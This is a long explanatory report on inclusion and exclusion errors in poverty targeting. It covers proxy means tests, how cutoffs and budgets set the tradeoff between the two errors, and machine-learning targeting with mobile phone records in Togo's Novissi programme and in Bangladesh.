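# Inclusion and Exclusion Errors in Machine-Learned Poverty Targeting: How the Tradeoff Is Set and Who Should Set It

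## The two kinds of error and the budget behind them

Poverty targeting means selecting the poor people in a population to receive public support. Much of it is done for cash transfer programmes, in which a government or aid agency pays households directly, usually at regular intervals and sometimes on conditions such as keeping children in school. *Evaluating the Targeting Effectiveness of Social Transfers* (Devereux, Masset and colleagues, 2015) gives two main reasons for selecting recipients instead of paying everyone. One is fairness, since many societies regard the poverty in their midst as unacceptable, and the other is that a limited budget reduces poverty more if it goes to poor people. Targeting spread from the 1980s, when, according to *Targeting and Universalism in Poverty Reduction* (Mkandawire, 2005), tight budgets and a change in political ideas moved governments and donors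 away from universal benefits.

To select poor people, a government needs to know who they are. A tax office in a rich country can check what an applicant declares against payslips and bank records. In many poorer countries, most people work on their own farms or in informal trade, and nobody records what they earn. Governments there measure living standards with surveys that ask a sample of households what they ate, bought and used. Statisticians convert the answers into consumption, the value of what a household uses up per person per day. These surveys are expensive and usually take place only every few years, as Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) point out for Sri Lanka in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*. They also cover only a sample, while a national programme may have to judge millions of households.

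Analysts know consumption only for the surveyed households, so they use those households to fit a model that estimates consumption from information that is cheap to collect for everybody. In a proxy means test, the established version, this information is easily checked traits such as housing, assets and household size; newer systems use mobile phone records or satellite images. Officials then use the model to rank all households by predicted consumption and pay those below a cutoff. Some predictions are wrong, so some poor households get nothing and some better-off households get paid.

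### Two errors with two denominators

The target group is the set of people a programme means to reach, such as everyone below a poverty line. Two ratios describe how far the actual selection departs from it:

exclusion error = households in the target group that the programme does not select ÷ all households in the target group

inclusion error = selected households outside the target group ÷ all selected households

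Exclusion error is a share of the poor and inclusion error is a share of recipients, so the two percentages cannot be added together. The UN World Food Programme's *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025), guidance for its country offices, gives an example in which the eligibility rules leave out 30 of 70 vulnerable households, an exclusion error of 43%. The rules admit 50 households, 10 of which are not vulnerable, an inclusion error of 20%. Other authors sometimes use different denominators, such as all non-poor households, which gives a much smaller inclusion error, so a reader comparing two programmes has to check the denominators first.

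In a hypothetical district, 300 of the 1,000 households are poor. An imperfect model ranks all 1,000 by predicted consumption, and the programme pays households in order, starting with the lowest, until its places run out.

| Places | Poor households reached | Poor households missed | Non-poor households paid | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 110 | 190 | 40 | 63% | 27% |
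| 300 | 180 | 120 | 120 | 40% | 40% |
| 450 | 235 | 65 | 215 | 22% | 48% |

All three rows use the same model and ranking. Only the number of places changes, which raises coverage, the share of the whole population that the programme selects, from 15% to 30% to 45%. A reader might call the programme precise but stingy after seeing only the first row, or generous but poorly targeted after seeing only the last.

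Much of the exclusion in the first row comes from the limited number of places. With 150 places and 300 poor households, even a perfect ranking would miss half of the poor. The other 40 missed households result from the model's ranking errors, which gave their places to 40 non-poor households. In general, when there are fewer places than poor households, the exclusion error cannot fall below one minus the ratio of places to poor households. When there are more places than poor households, the inclusion error has a minimum instead. With 450 places, even a perfect ranking would include 150 non-poor households, an inclusion error of 33%.

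These floors are high in practice. The World Bank's book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (2022) cites figures for Ethiopia, where 34% of people were poor and social assistance reached 8% of the population. The figures were 34% and 6% for Kenya, and 47% and 13% for Tanzania. Even if every recipient in Ethiopia had been poor, about three quarters of the country's poor would have received nothing. Shrinking aid budgets push the floor up. Official development assistance fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, and humanitarian aid by 35.8%, according to OECD figures quoted in *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026).

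### Why the errors coincide when places equal the poor

The two errors are equal in the middle row, at 40% each, because there is exactly one place for each poor household. Every non-poor household that takes a place therefore leaves one poor household without one. If P is the number of poor households, T the number of places and H the number of poor households that the programme reaches, the exclusion error is (P − H) ÷ P and the inclusion error is (T − H) ÷ T. These are equal when T equals P.

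Evaluators very often define the target group as the poorest 20% or 30% of households and let the model select the same percentage. Algama and colleagues, who do this for administrative areas, note that the inclusion and exclusion errors are then equal, and that a target group of another size would make them differ. Kidd (2013), in the training presentation *Targeting in social protection*, gives the example of a population of 100 with 20 eligible people and 20 places, ten of which go to the wrong people, so both errors are 50%. Kidd then asks which error is more important to address. The example cannot help answer that question, because with 20 places for 20 eligible people, neither error can fall without the other.

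The convention is sound because it gives a single score that does not depend on the size of the budget, so two models can be compared on equal terms. The consultancy Development Pathways examined 38 schemes and registries in 23 countries, and one of its two measures was exclusion against each scheme's intended coverage. For a scheme meant for a tenth of the population, the target group is the poorest tenth. This is a fair test of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a tenth was the right size. A government that reads only the accuracy figure will not learn that it could have reduced exclusion errors by accepting more inclusion errors, or the reverse.

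Real surveys show the same pattern as the invented district. Nowak built a score for ranking households that need humanitarian aid and ran it on several open surveys, including one from a settlement for displaced people in Kismayo, Somalia. Of the 1,154 households there, 641 fell below 35 on the Food Consumption Score, a standard index of household diet. With places for 15% of the households, the exclusion error was 74.6% and the inclusion error 5.8%. With 641 places, both were 18.2%. The quota caused nearly all the exclusion at 15%, since even a perfect ranking would have missed 73% of the 641 households with only 173 places. In a survey from Colombia, 160 of 3,101 households met a stricter definition of need, so places for 15% of the households exceeded the number in need. The exclusion error was 10% and the inclusion error 69%, compared with 50% for both with 160 places. These figures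 show how the quota affects the errors, but they are poor evidence of accuracy because the Food Consumption Score is one of the inputs to Nowak's score.

The same list of recipients can have different error rates depending on the target group. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* gives the example of a ten-person economy with four poor people and enough money to cover two, which the administrators intend for the two poorest. If the payments go to the other two poor people instead, the inclusion and exclusion errors are both 100% when the target group is the two poorest. When the target group is everyone below the poverty line, the inclusion error is zero and the exclusion error is 50%, the same as if the two poorest had been paid.

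Under WFP's guidance, offices that lack the funding to help everyone in need should treat the households beyond the budget as "excluded by design". They should leave these households out of the exclusion error but still report their number for fundraising. This protects field staff from blame for a shortfall they did not cause, and it separates underfunding from targeting mistakes, which have different remedies. But a funding cut can then leave thousands more people without help while the reported exclusion error stays the same. This report therefore keeps the target group fixed when the budget changes, unless a source defines it otherwise.

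Random selection has an inclusion error equal to the non-poor share of the population and an exclusion error equal to the share that the programme does not cover. The same guidance is therefore wrong to make it a general rule that offices should never accept an error of 50% or more because selection would then be no better than random. In the invented district, drawing 300 households by lot would reach about 90 poor ones, and both errors would be 70%. A model with errors of 50% would improve on chance there, but in a region where 80% of people are poor, a lottery would have an inclusion error of only 20%.

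### Improving the model and moving the cutoff

There are two ways to lower an error, and they have very different consequences. The first is to rank households better. If a new model reached 220 poor households with 300 places instead of 180, both errors would drop from 40% to 27%, and poor households as a group would lose nothing. Algama and colleagues found a similar gap between methods in Sri Lanka, where they tried to identify the poorest quarter of the country's smallest administrative divisions, as ranked by a census index of household assets. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, identified 83% of them from phone and satellite data. Ranking the divisions by their brightness at night identified 45%. Each method selected a quarter of the divisions, so both errors were 17% with the random forest and 55% with the brightness ranking.

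The second way is to move the cutoff, which reduces one error but increases the other. In the invented district, going from 150 to 300 places adds 70 poor households and 80 that are not poor. The next 150 places add 55 poor households and 95 that are not. The tradeoff gets worse because the model has already ranked the households it most easily identifies as poor first. Better data or a better algorithm can improve the tradeoff, but neither can determine where to set the cutoff.

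Discussions of "reducing inclusion error" often don't distinguish between ranking households more accurately and setting a stricter cutoff. Better ranking frees places for poor households, while a stricter cutoff removes poor households along with the others. For example, cutting the district's programme from 300 places to 150 lowers the inclusion error from 40% to 27% but drops 70 poor households.

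### Which error gets attention

The standard reference for the two errors is Cornia and Stewart's *Two errors of targeting* (1993), which grew out of a study for UNICEF of food programmes in nine countries. They called payments to the non-poor E-mistakes, for excess coverage, and failures to reach the poor F-mistakes, for failure of the programme's main purpose. After weighing the two in existing programmes, they concluded that universal benefits did better than precisely targeted ones in most cases. Devereux and colleagues report that Cornia and Stewart also suggested counting an exclusion error several times as heavily as an inclusion error, since failing a person in need does more harm than wasting some money.

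Their paper was an early challenge to the habit, which persists, of watching inclusion errors more closely than exclusion errors. Part of the cause is practical. A programme has a list of the people it pays, and an auditor can visit them, but the people it wrongly turned away may not be on any list. WFP's guidance acknowledges that an office which cannot afford to interview non-recipients can calculate only the inclusion error of its implementation. There are also political causes. A paper from the think tank ODI describes how the belief that benefits should not "leak" combines with finance ministries' concern for value for money, and World Bank training slides associate inclusion errors with media attention and exclusion errors with disenfranchisement. Journalists can find people who wrongly receive a grant more easily than people who were wrongly refused one.

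The strongest reply to Cornia and Stewart concerns the budget. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* distinguishes programmes that have fewer places than there are poor people from those that have enough for all of them. When places are short, a non-poor recipient takes one that a poor household could have had, so even an official who cares only about exclusion errors has reason to reduce inclusion errors too. Once the budget covers all the poor, removing a non-poor recipient saves money but doesn't help the programme reach more poor households. How much an inclusion error matters therefore depends on whether the budget is really fixed. Mkandawire doubts that it always is. He argues that fiscal constraints often result from earlier decisions to limit the state, and that advocates of targeting then present them as unavoidable.

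Mkandawire also observes that technical vocabulary cannot remove the value judgements in this debate, including how people weigh different costs and benefits. Value specification means making such judgements explicit by stating what a system should aim at and how much each kind of mistake matters, so that its objective matches what the people responsible want. For a targeted transfer, this means at least saying who the target group is and how many non-poor households one would pay to avoid missing one poor household.

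In the invented district, choosing a programme size implies a judgement about how much worse it is to miss a poor household than to pay a non-poor one, even if nobody states it. Suppose there is money for any of the three sizes, and ignore for now how much each household gains from a payment. Moving from 150 places to 300 means paying 80 more non-poor households to reach 70 more poor ones, which is worth doing only if missing a poor household is at least 1.14 times as bad as paying a non-poor one. Moving from 300 to 450 is worth doing if it is at least 1.73 times as bad. An official who picks 300 places because 300 households are poor has acted as though the right ratio lay between 1.14 and 1.73. At a ratio of three, which is roughly what "several times" suggests, the official would have chosen 450.

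## Building a proxy means test

Chile began using a proxy means test in 1980. A social worker recorded a household's location, housing, members, schooling and work on a form called the Ficha CAS. The resulting score determined the household's access to two large cash transfers and to water and housing subsidies. Programmes in poor countries rarely tested applicants' incomes, and those that did could do little to check the answers. For Jamaica's food stamps, a social worker visited to see whether the home looked grossly out of line with the reported income, but followed no form or scoring rule. Grosh and Baker (1995), in *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs*, proposed that such programmes score the traits their staff already observed, and tested the idea on survey data from Jamaica, Bolivia and Peru.

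Governments across the world have since adopted some version of the method (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2017). It underlies Pakistan's Benazir Income Support Programme, Mexico's Progresa transfers and Colombia's Sisbén, according to *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026). Sisbén is a social registry, a government database of households and their traits that programmes use to select recipients. Georgia, Tanzania, Indonesia and the Palestinian Authority have also used proxy means tests.

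### From a survey to a score

Building a proxy means test starts with a consumption survey of a few thousand households (about 4,000 in the Jamaican survey). Statisticians calculate each household's consumption by adding up its spending and the value of gifts, food it grew, and the use of its own home and durable goods. Grosh and Baker preferred consumption to income partly because people have less reason to understate it, and partly because it varies less over the year for farm workers and others with irregular earnings.

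The analyst then chooses proxies that staff can check. Location needs almost no checking, and a visitor can see the walls and the toilet. Schooling and occupation are harder to verify, and a family can hide a radio or a bicycle before the visit. A proxy only has to correlate with prosperity, not cause it, and the correlation may hold in only one place. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* mentions a formula from 2008–09 whose designers improved its predictions by counting camels in one dry region, where subsistence farmers kept them for trade.

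Consumption is highly skewed, with a few households far above the rest, so analysts usually work with its logarithm. A regression finds the weights that bring predicted log consumption as close as possible to actual log consumption in the survey, usually by minimising the squared differences, though analysts can choose another loss function. The prediction and the selection rule are:

predicted log consumption = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

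select the household if predicted log consumption < log of the cutoff

Here x₁ to xₖ are the household's traits, b₁ to bₖ are their weights, and a is a starting score that every household gets. The regression estimates the average consumption of households with the same traits. The rule compares this estimate with the cutoff, but the household's own consumption may be well above or below the estimate.

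A formula with many proxies can fit the quirks of one sample and predict badly for other households. Analysts guard against this by testing the formula on households left out of the regression. In cross-validation, for example, they divide the survey into ten groups, fit the formula on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. The World Bank's book also advises checking the errors for people such as the elderly living alone, because a formula that is accurate on average can be inaccurate for them.

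Once the weights are fixed, an official can calculate a household's score by hand. This scorecard uses illustrative weights from *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, interpreted here as effects on log consumption. The starting score, the three households and the cutoff of $2.25 per person per day are hypothetical.

| Trait and weight | Household A | Household B | Household C |
|---|---|---|---|
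| Starting score | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Caretaker has secondary schooling: 0.088 | – | 0.088 | – |
| Piped water inside the home: 0.447 | – | – | 0.447 |
| Electric or solar lighting: 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Gas for cooking: 0.561 | – | – | – |
| Total | 0.768 | 0.856 | 1.215 |
| Predicted consumption | $2.16 | $2.35 | $3.37 |
| Result | selected | not selected | not selected |

Household B loses the transfer because its caretaker went to secondary school. Household C has the same schooling, lighting and stove as household A, but its indoor tap raises the prediction by 56%. The increase makes sense if only better-off families can afford a tap, but if a public works project has just connected the whole village, C may eat no better than A.

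Officials apply the formula to every household in the registry, so unregistered households get no score. The programme then either selects every household whose prediction is below a fixed amount or pays households in order of score until its places run out.

### Grosh and Baker's results

In their main simulation, Grosh and Baker set both the poverty line and the cutoff at the 30th percentile of consumption per person in Jamaica, and called the choice of cutoff "essentially an arbitrary decision". They then added information to the formula in stages. R² is the share of the variation in consumption that the proxies explain.

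| Information in the formula | R² | Share of people selected | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.11 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Location and housing | 0.21 | about 3.5% | 92% | 31% |
| Location, housing and family | 0.36 | 26% | 41% | 34% |
| All of these and durable goods | 0.41 | 27% | 41% | 34% |

Even the full formula missed 41% of the poor, and 34% of the people it selected were not poor. Durable goods, which applicants can hide, added almost nothing in Jamaica, so Grosh and Baker thought a programme worried about false answers might do as well without them. A formula with only the five strongest proxies (area, household size, electricity, toilet and telephone) had an exclusion error of 48%. The full formula had an exclusion error of 39% and an inclusion error of 24% in urban Bolivia, and 54% and 35% in Lima. In Lima, 90% of people had electricity, so having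 it revealed little about a household, and an economic crisis had just made many educated people poor.

Grosh and Baker found these exclusion errors disappointing but still thought the method useful. With the same budget, the full formula cut a Jamaican index of poverty severity by 44%, compared with 12% for an equal payment to everyone. This was a simulation in which the whole budget went on transfers and every selected person received one, so it gives an upper bound on what a real programme could have achieved.

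### The pull toward the average

The location-only formula selected nobody in Jamaica, although 30% of people were poor. It gave all households in an area the same prediction, and that prediction was not below the cutoff in any area. Formulas with more proxies also average out differences between households, but to a smaller degree. Some families with earth floors, firewood stoves and five children live on much less than others like them because of illness, debt or a failed harvest. The formula predicts the average consumption for all of them, so it overestimates the consumption of the poorest and underestimates that of the best off.

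The size of the effect depends on R². If log consumption and its predictions both follow bell curves, then for households at any given level of consumption:

average predicted log consumption = population mean + R² × (actual log consumption − population mean)

Suppose the median household in a country lives on $3.00 per person per day, the standard deviation of log consumption is 0.6, and the proxies explain half the variation in log consumption. The typical prediction is halfway, on the log scale, between a household's actual consumption and $3.00. The model typically predicts $1.73 for a household living on $1.00 and $5.20 for one living on $9.00. Individual predictions scatter around these values.

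The poorest 30% of households in this country live on less than $2.19. A programme for them could set its cutoff at $2.19, or raise it to $2.40 so that the formula selects exactly 30% of households.

| Actual consumption | Typical prediction | Chance of selection, cutoff $2.19 | Chance of selection, cutoff $2.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1.73 | 78% | 86% |
| $2.00 | $2.45 | 35% | 47% |
| $3.00 | $3.00 | 15% | 23% |
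| $5.00 | $3.87 | 3% | 6% |

With the poverty line as the cutoff, the programme selects only 23% of households and turns away 22% of those living on $1.00. The shortfall is worse at lower cutoffs. The poorest 5% live on less than $1.12, but the formula predicts consumption that low for only 1% of households. A programme for the poorest 5% that used $1.12 as its cutoff would therefore miss at least 80% of them.

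Paying households in order of score until the places run out avoids this shortfall, because the pull toward the average does not change the order of the predictions. Households with the same traits still get the same score, so in the example 14% of households living on $1.00 miss out when the programme has a place for every poor household.

Real surveys show the same pattern. Yamin quotes average errors from a 2018 study of nine African countries by Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, in which a basic proxy means test had an exclusion error of about 72% and an inclusion error of about 37%. These rates imply that the formula selected fewer than half as many households as were poor.

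The people the formula misses are more often near the poverty line than far below it. In Jamaica, half of the wrongly excluded people were in the tenth of the population just under the line, and 17% were in the poorest tenth. Given the overall exclusion error of 41%, the formula missed about three fifths of the people just under the line and about a fifth of the poorest tenth. Grosh and Baker considered the errors near the line less serious. That is reasonable, but a fifth is still a large share of the poorest people to miss.

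One remedy is to fit the formula only to poorer households. When Grosh and Baker used only the poorest half of the Jamaican sample, the exclusion error fell to 13% and the inclusion error to 28%. These low errors partly reflect the test sample, because they also tested the formula only on that half, where 60% of people were poor. The formula selected about 74% of the people in that half, and choosing the same number by lot would have missed only 26% of the poor, with an inclusion error of 40%. The result holds for a real programme only if better-off people never apply.

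### What machine learning changed

An ordinary regression adds up the separate effects of each variable unless the analyst includes terms that combine variables. More flexible machine learning methods, such as random forests, can find combinations without these terms. For example, if a tin roof goes with poverty in cities but with comfort in villages, a random forest can pick this up from the data.

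Machine learning's gains over regression on the same survey data have been small. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* tested 19 algorithms on 17 household surveys from sub-Saharan Africa, with 100 subsamples of each. Most differences in performance were below 5%, and the two best performers overall were a machine learning model and a traditional regression. In Mongolia, none of seven algorithms improved on a recalibrated regression except in one part of the country, where the gain was about 2%. The rankings also depended on the performance measure. One algorithm was among the best on a measure that favours low exclusion errors and among the worst on one that weighs inclusion and exclusion errors equally, so an official has to decide which error matters more before choosing an algorithm.

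New data have helped more. Machine learning models with additional data lowered both the inclusion and the exclusion error from about 38% to 28% in Colombia and from about 30% to 24% in Costa Rica. According to the book, most such improvements will probably come from the data rather than the algorithms. Since both errors fell together, the Colombian gain came from better ranking. With the same number of places, the program would reach another 100 of every 1,000 poor households, but 280 would still get nothing.

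There may be as much to gain from using the same predictions differently. Yamin considers a programme that pays each household according to its predicted distance below the poverty line. The usual rule treats the predictions as exact, which concentrates the budget on the households with the largest predicted gaps, some of which are large only because of prediction error. Yamin's alternative pools information across households and accounts for how precise each prediction is, which spreads smaller payments over more people. In simulations with surveys from nine African countries, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual rule for the same budget and with the same regression predictions. It also achieved 24.5% of the improvement possible with perfect information, compared with 14.6% for the usual rule with those predictions and 20.7% for the usual rule with predictions from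 XGBoost, a flexible machine learning method. This measure of improvement penalises payments that lift a household above the poverty line, which not every government would count as a loss.

### How a formula ages

A score becomes less accurate over time for two reasons. First, the relationship between proxies and consumption changes, so the weights go out of date. Ten or fifteen years before the World Bank's book appeared, for example, owning a mobile phone could suggest that a household was not poor, but in most countries it no longer does. Second, households change when a child is born, a wage earner leaves or the roof falls in, but the registry still holds the old answers.

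Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, measured both effects with nationwide surveys from four African countries over ten years. Inclusion and exclusion errors averaged 42.4% with fresh data and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes typically update their data only every five to eight years, by which time errors would be about 51% to 56%. A workshop abstract of the study, based on six low- and middle-income countries, reported that accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year, so the rate does not seem to depend much on the choice of countries.

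Old household data did about three times as much damage as old weights. This matters for budgets because an analyst can refit the formula in an office when a new survey comes out, but updating the registry means collecting data again from a large part of the population. The Palestinian Authority's experience is consistent with this finding. It tested its formula, based on a 2007 survey, against 2009 data, decided that the gain from updating it was too small to justify a change, and worked on delivery instead. But the survey was only two years old, so the test is weak evidence about what happens after eight.

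Some programmes start with a formula built on old data. When Tanzania expanded its cash transfer programme in 2011, it estimated a new formula from a 2006 survey. It did not revise the formula until 2015, when it used data from 2011. Aiken and colleagues conclude that most programmes should update both the registry and the formula every one to three years. They weigh the cost of surveys against the losses from paying the wrong people, so a government that worries more about exclusion errors should update more often.

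Updating the formula also moves money from some households to others. Georgia revised the formula for its main anti-poverty programme in 2015, partly to remove durable goods that people could easily hide. According to *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, households without children made up 44% of the total but 79% of those that lost eligibility. Households with three or more children made up 9% of the total and 28% of those that gained it. The government tested the new rules on a sample of past applicants before introducing them and then added compensation for some of those who lost out, including pensioners living alone and people with disabilities.

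A family that spends its transfers on a better roof can lose eligibility, because it scores as less poor at the next assessment even if its earnings have not changed. Mexico's Oportunidades programme dealt with this by setting a higher threshold for leaving than for entering, so two families with the same score could be treated differently depending on whether they were already enrolled.

### Value judgements in the formula

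By the time anyone decides how many places to offer, the formula already contains several value judgements. One is the choice of survey, because poverty changes over the year and a survey after the harvest can identify different people as poor than one in the lean season. Survey errors also affect some designs more than others. *A very poor means test?* estimates that errors in reported consumption increase targeting errors by 10% to 34% when the poverty line is a fixed $1.25 a day, but have little effect when the target group is the poorest 30%. This is probably because such errors change households' measured consumption much more than their ranking.

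Analysts must also decide how to compare families of different sizes. Dividing consumption by the number of people treats a baby as needing as much as an adult, which makes large families look poorer. Georgia's formula instead uses an index of need based on adult equivalents, which can give household members different weights. The choice shifts money between families with many children and, for instance, elderly couples, so it is not purely statistical.

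Separate formulas for cities and countryside made little difference in Jamaica, so Grosh and Baker recommended a single formula. Indonesia pooled several years of large surveys to build about 500 formulas, one for each district, and accuracy improved with each finer division. But location terms can give different results to two families with identical homes and possessions who live on either side of a district boundary.

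A proxy that predicts well may still be unacceptable. Ethnicity, for example, may strongly predict consumption where one group has long been poorer than others. Including it would direct more money to that group, but it would count against poor families from richer groups. Many governments would reject it on principle or for fear of causing resentment. Leaving ethnicity out does not make the formula neutral, since region and housing materials may carry much of the same information. The sex of the household head raises the same objection, but Grosh and Baker included it in their formulas, and it is still a common proxy.

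Finally, the label, the quantity the model learns to predict, is almost always household consumption. Brown and colleagues warn that this may be a poor guide to how individuals within the household live. Dividing the total by the number of members assumes that everyone gets an equal share. A widow who eats last in her son's home is recorded at the family average, and a better algorithm would not identify her as poor because the survey never measured what she consumed.

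## Targeting with phone records in Togo, Bangladesh and Afghanistan

A proxy means test needs a registry that describes every household a programme might pay. Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, had no such registry when COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. The 2011 census did not collect data on wealth, and more recent surveys of living standards covered only a small fraction of households. The government did not have the time or money to build a registry during the pandemic. More than half the population lived below the international poverty line, and lockdowns had stopped many people from working.

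The government did have a voter roll, updated in late 2019, that listed the home area and occupation of 3.6 million voters. On 8 April 2020 it used the roll to launch Novissi, which means "solidarity" in the Ewé language. Applicants dialled in from any mobile phone and entered their voter number. The programme paid them through mobile money, an account run by a phone operator that works without a bank. The first phase was for informal workers, mainly in and around the capital, Lomé. Women received about $22.50 a month and men $20, for three months. The World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021) reports that the programme had paid 572,852 people by September 2020.

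Informal work was a sensible criterion for reaching people who had lost their jobs in the lockdown, but a bad one for reaching the poorest, because poverty in Togo is more than twice as common in rural areas as in cities.

### Choosing recipients in the countryside

In autumn 2020 the government planned to extend Novissi to rural areas with about $4 million from GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. The government wanted to pay the poorest phone users in the poorest parts of the country. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the selection system they built for this purpose and compare it with the alternatives.

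To find the poorest places in Togo, the researchers used published estimates of relative wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square in the country, produced by a model trained on satellite images and household surveys in neighbouring countries. They averaged the estimates, weighted by population, for each of the 397 cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units, and the government chose the poorest 100. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting*, a longer version of the study, that the government settled on 100 to focus on the poorest villages without concentrating too heavily on a few regions. The estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with average consumption in a national survey, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but that survey was too small to measure individual cantons well.

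The second step was to rank the people living there. In September and October 2020, interviewers called 30,244 numbers that probably belonged to people in the eligible cantons and completed 10,701 interviews, of which 8,915 were usable. Measuring consumption had taken about three hours per household in the national survey, too long for a phone call, so the interviewers asked about assets and family instead. The researchers gave each respondent a proxy means test score based on 12 traits and trained the new model to predict it.

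Togo's two phone operators supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile money payments. The records included times, durations and cell towers but not the content of calls or texts. For each subscriber the researchers calculated between 857 and 1,042 measures, such as the number of contacts and the share of calls made at night. They trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict the label from these measures. The most useful measures showed which parts of the country a person called from. The researchers applied the model to 5.7 million subscribers and gave the government a list of the SIM cards that qualified.

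People who registered in the 100 cantons qualified if their predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day. This cutoff came from the budget, which was enough to pay the poorest 29% of registrants, those with predicted consumption up to roughly $1.25. The international poverty line was then $1.90, and about three quarters of the surveyed phone users fell below it according to their proxy means test scores. The government chose the number of cantons and the order of priority, while the size of GiveDirectly's contribution and of each payment determined the consumption cutoff.

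The 29% is a share of the people who registered, not of everyone in the 100 cantons. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers* reports that the funding covered about 57,000 of the roughly 580,000 people in those cantons, or one in ten.

Women in the rural phase received about $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months, according to *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. The programme later grew, and GiveDirectly says it enrolled and paid over 138,500 people using the phone-based method. Across all its phases, Novissi paid a total of about $32 million to about 820,000 people.

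To measure the effects of the payments, the researchers randomly assigned 49,083 eligible people either to receive them from November 2020 or to receive the same total as a lump sum from June 2021. By May 2021, the early payments had improved food security by 0.064 standard deviations and mental health by 0.072. These are small gains from transfers worth $65 to $78 in total.

### How accurate the phone model was

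Aiken and colleagues compared the phone model with the other options on the 8,915 phone users from the rural survey and on 4,171 households with an active phone number from the 2018–19 national survey. They used the second sample to simulate a nationwide programme and defined poverty by consumption, which the national survey had measured. In both samples the target group was the poorest 29%, and each method selected 29% of the sample. The table gives the exclusion errors.

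| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (40 in the country) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Scorecard of ten questions | – | 40% |
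| Proxy means test | – | 37% |
| Random selection | 70% | 71% |

The study found that the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% relative to the geographic options the government considered. These are relative changes from two different analyses. In the rural programme, exclusion errors fell from 67% when paying people in the poorest cantons to 53% with the phone model, a 21% drop. In the national simulation, the same comparison showed a drop from 52% to 50%, or 4%. The study also found that the phone model's exclusion errors were 9–35% higher than those of methods that need a registry. That range compares the model's 50% in the national simulation with 46% for the asset index and 37% for the proxy means test.

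Out of every 1,000 people in the rural target group, the phone model would have selected 470 and missed 530, while canton targeting would have selected 330. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, quotes the same 47% and 33% as evidence of improvement. The improvement is real, but canton targeting was a weak baseline, since a lottery would have selected 30%. Everyone in the comparison lived in or near cantons that the first step had already identified as poor, so location could do little more to distinguish them. Prefecture targeting selected 39%, but that figure may be too high because prefecture was one of the traits in the proxy means test that defined who was poor.

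Paying farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model in the national simulation but worse in the rural programme. Its measured performance is an upper limit that depends on officials knowing which occupation is poorest, but anyone could understand and check the rule. The original informal-worker rule did worse than a lottery at finding the poorest, though that was not its purpose.

The advantage of phone records also depended on fresh data. The researchers repeated the rural test with a model trained on the 2018–19 survey, using the 7,064 respondents whose phone records went back far enough. The old model identified 46% of the target group with current phone records and 44% with old ones, compared with 51% for a new model and 43% for prefecture targeting. The proxy means test's 37% exclusion error is also a best case, because the researchers fitted the test to the same survey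 they evaluated it on.

The 53% exclusion error covers only mistakes in ranking. It leaves out people without a phone, who could not receive Novissi payments under any method, and people who never registered. Using the phone survey, Aiken and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the poorest 29% of phone users tried to register and that 47% of that group succeeded. Only 29% of the group both registered and scored low enough to be paid, so the overall exclusion error among phone users was 71%.

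### What the fixed number of places hides

Because the number of places equalled the size of the target group, each method's inclusion and exclusion errors were the same. The next table shows Aiken and colleagues' results for a larger target group. Each method still selects 29% of the rural sample, and only the definition of who should have been selected changes.

| Target group | Phone records: exclusion error | Phone records: inclusion error | Poorest cantons: exclusion error | Poorest cantons: inclusion error |
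|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 29% | 53% | 53% | 67% | 67% |
| Everyone below $1.43 a day | 61% | 36% | 68% | 47% |
| Everyone below $1.90 a day | 66% | 13% | 69% | 20% |

When the target group is the poorest 29%, the phone model's exclusion error is 14 percentage points lower than that of canton targeting. When the target group is everyone below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day, the gap is three points, and prefecture targeting does as well as the phone model. So many people in the sample were below that line that even a perfect ranking would have missed about 60% of them with the places available. Most of the exclusion at that line therefore came from the limited budget.

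Both target groups are defensible. A government that wants to find the poorest among many poor people has good reason to use phone records, and the researchers found that the method's advantage grows as the target group gets poorer. A government that believes everyone living on less than $1.90 a day is entitled to help would gain much more from a larger budget than from a better model. The headline comparison also assumes a fixed payment, but the same $4 million could have reached twice as many people with half as much each.

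### A three-way comparison in Bangladesh

Togo had no registry, so the phone model was never tested against a proxy means test in the field. In Bangladesh, researchers ran both on the same households, along with community-based targeting, in which local residents choose the recipients. For *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues worked with GiveDirectly and the government on a 2023 programme in Cox's Bazar, a southern district that hosts many Rohingya refugees. The programme paid 22,000 local households 30,000 taka each, about $300. The budget covered the poorest 21%.

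The researchers listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages, then interviewed 5,006 of them in 180 neighbourhoods to measure consumption and record 45 traits for a proxy means test. With the households' consent, all four phone operators in the area supplied records for March to July 2023, from which the team calculated 1,578 measures of phone use. For the community method, 12 to 25 residents met in each neighbourhood and picked out the poorest fifth, who received a separate payment of about $9.

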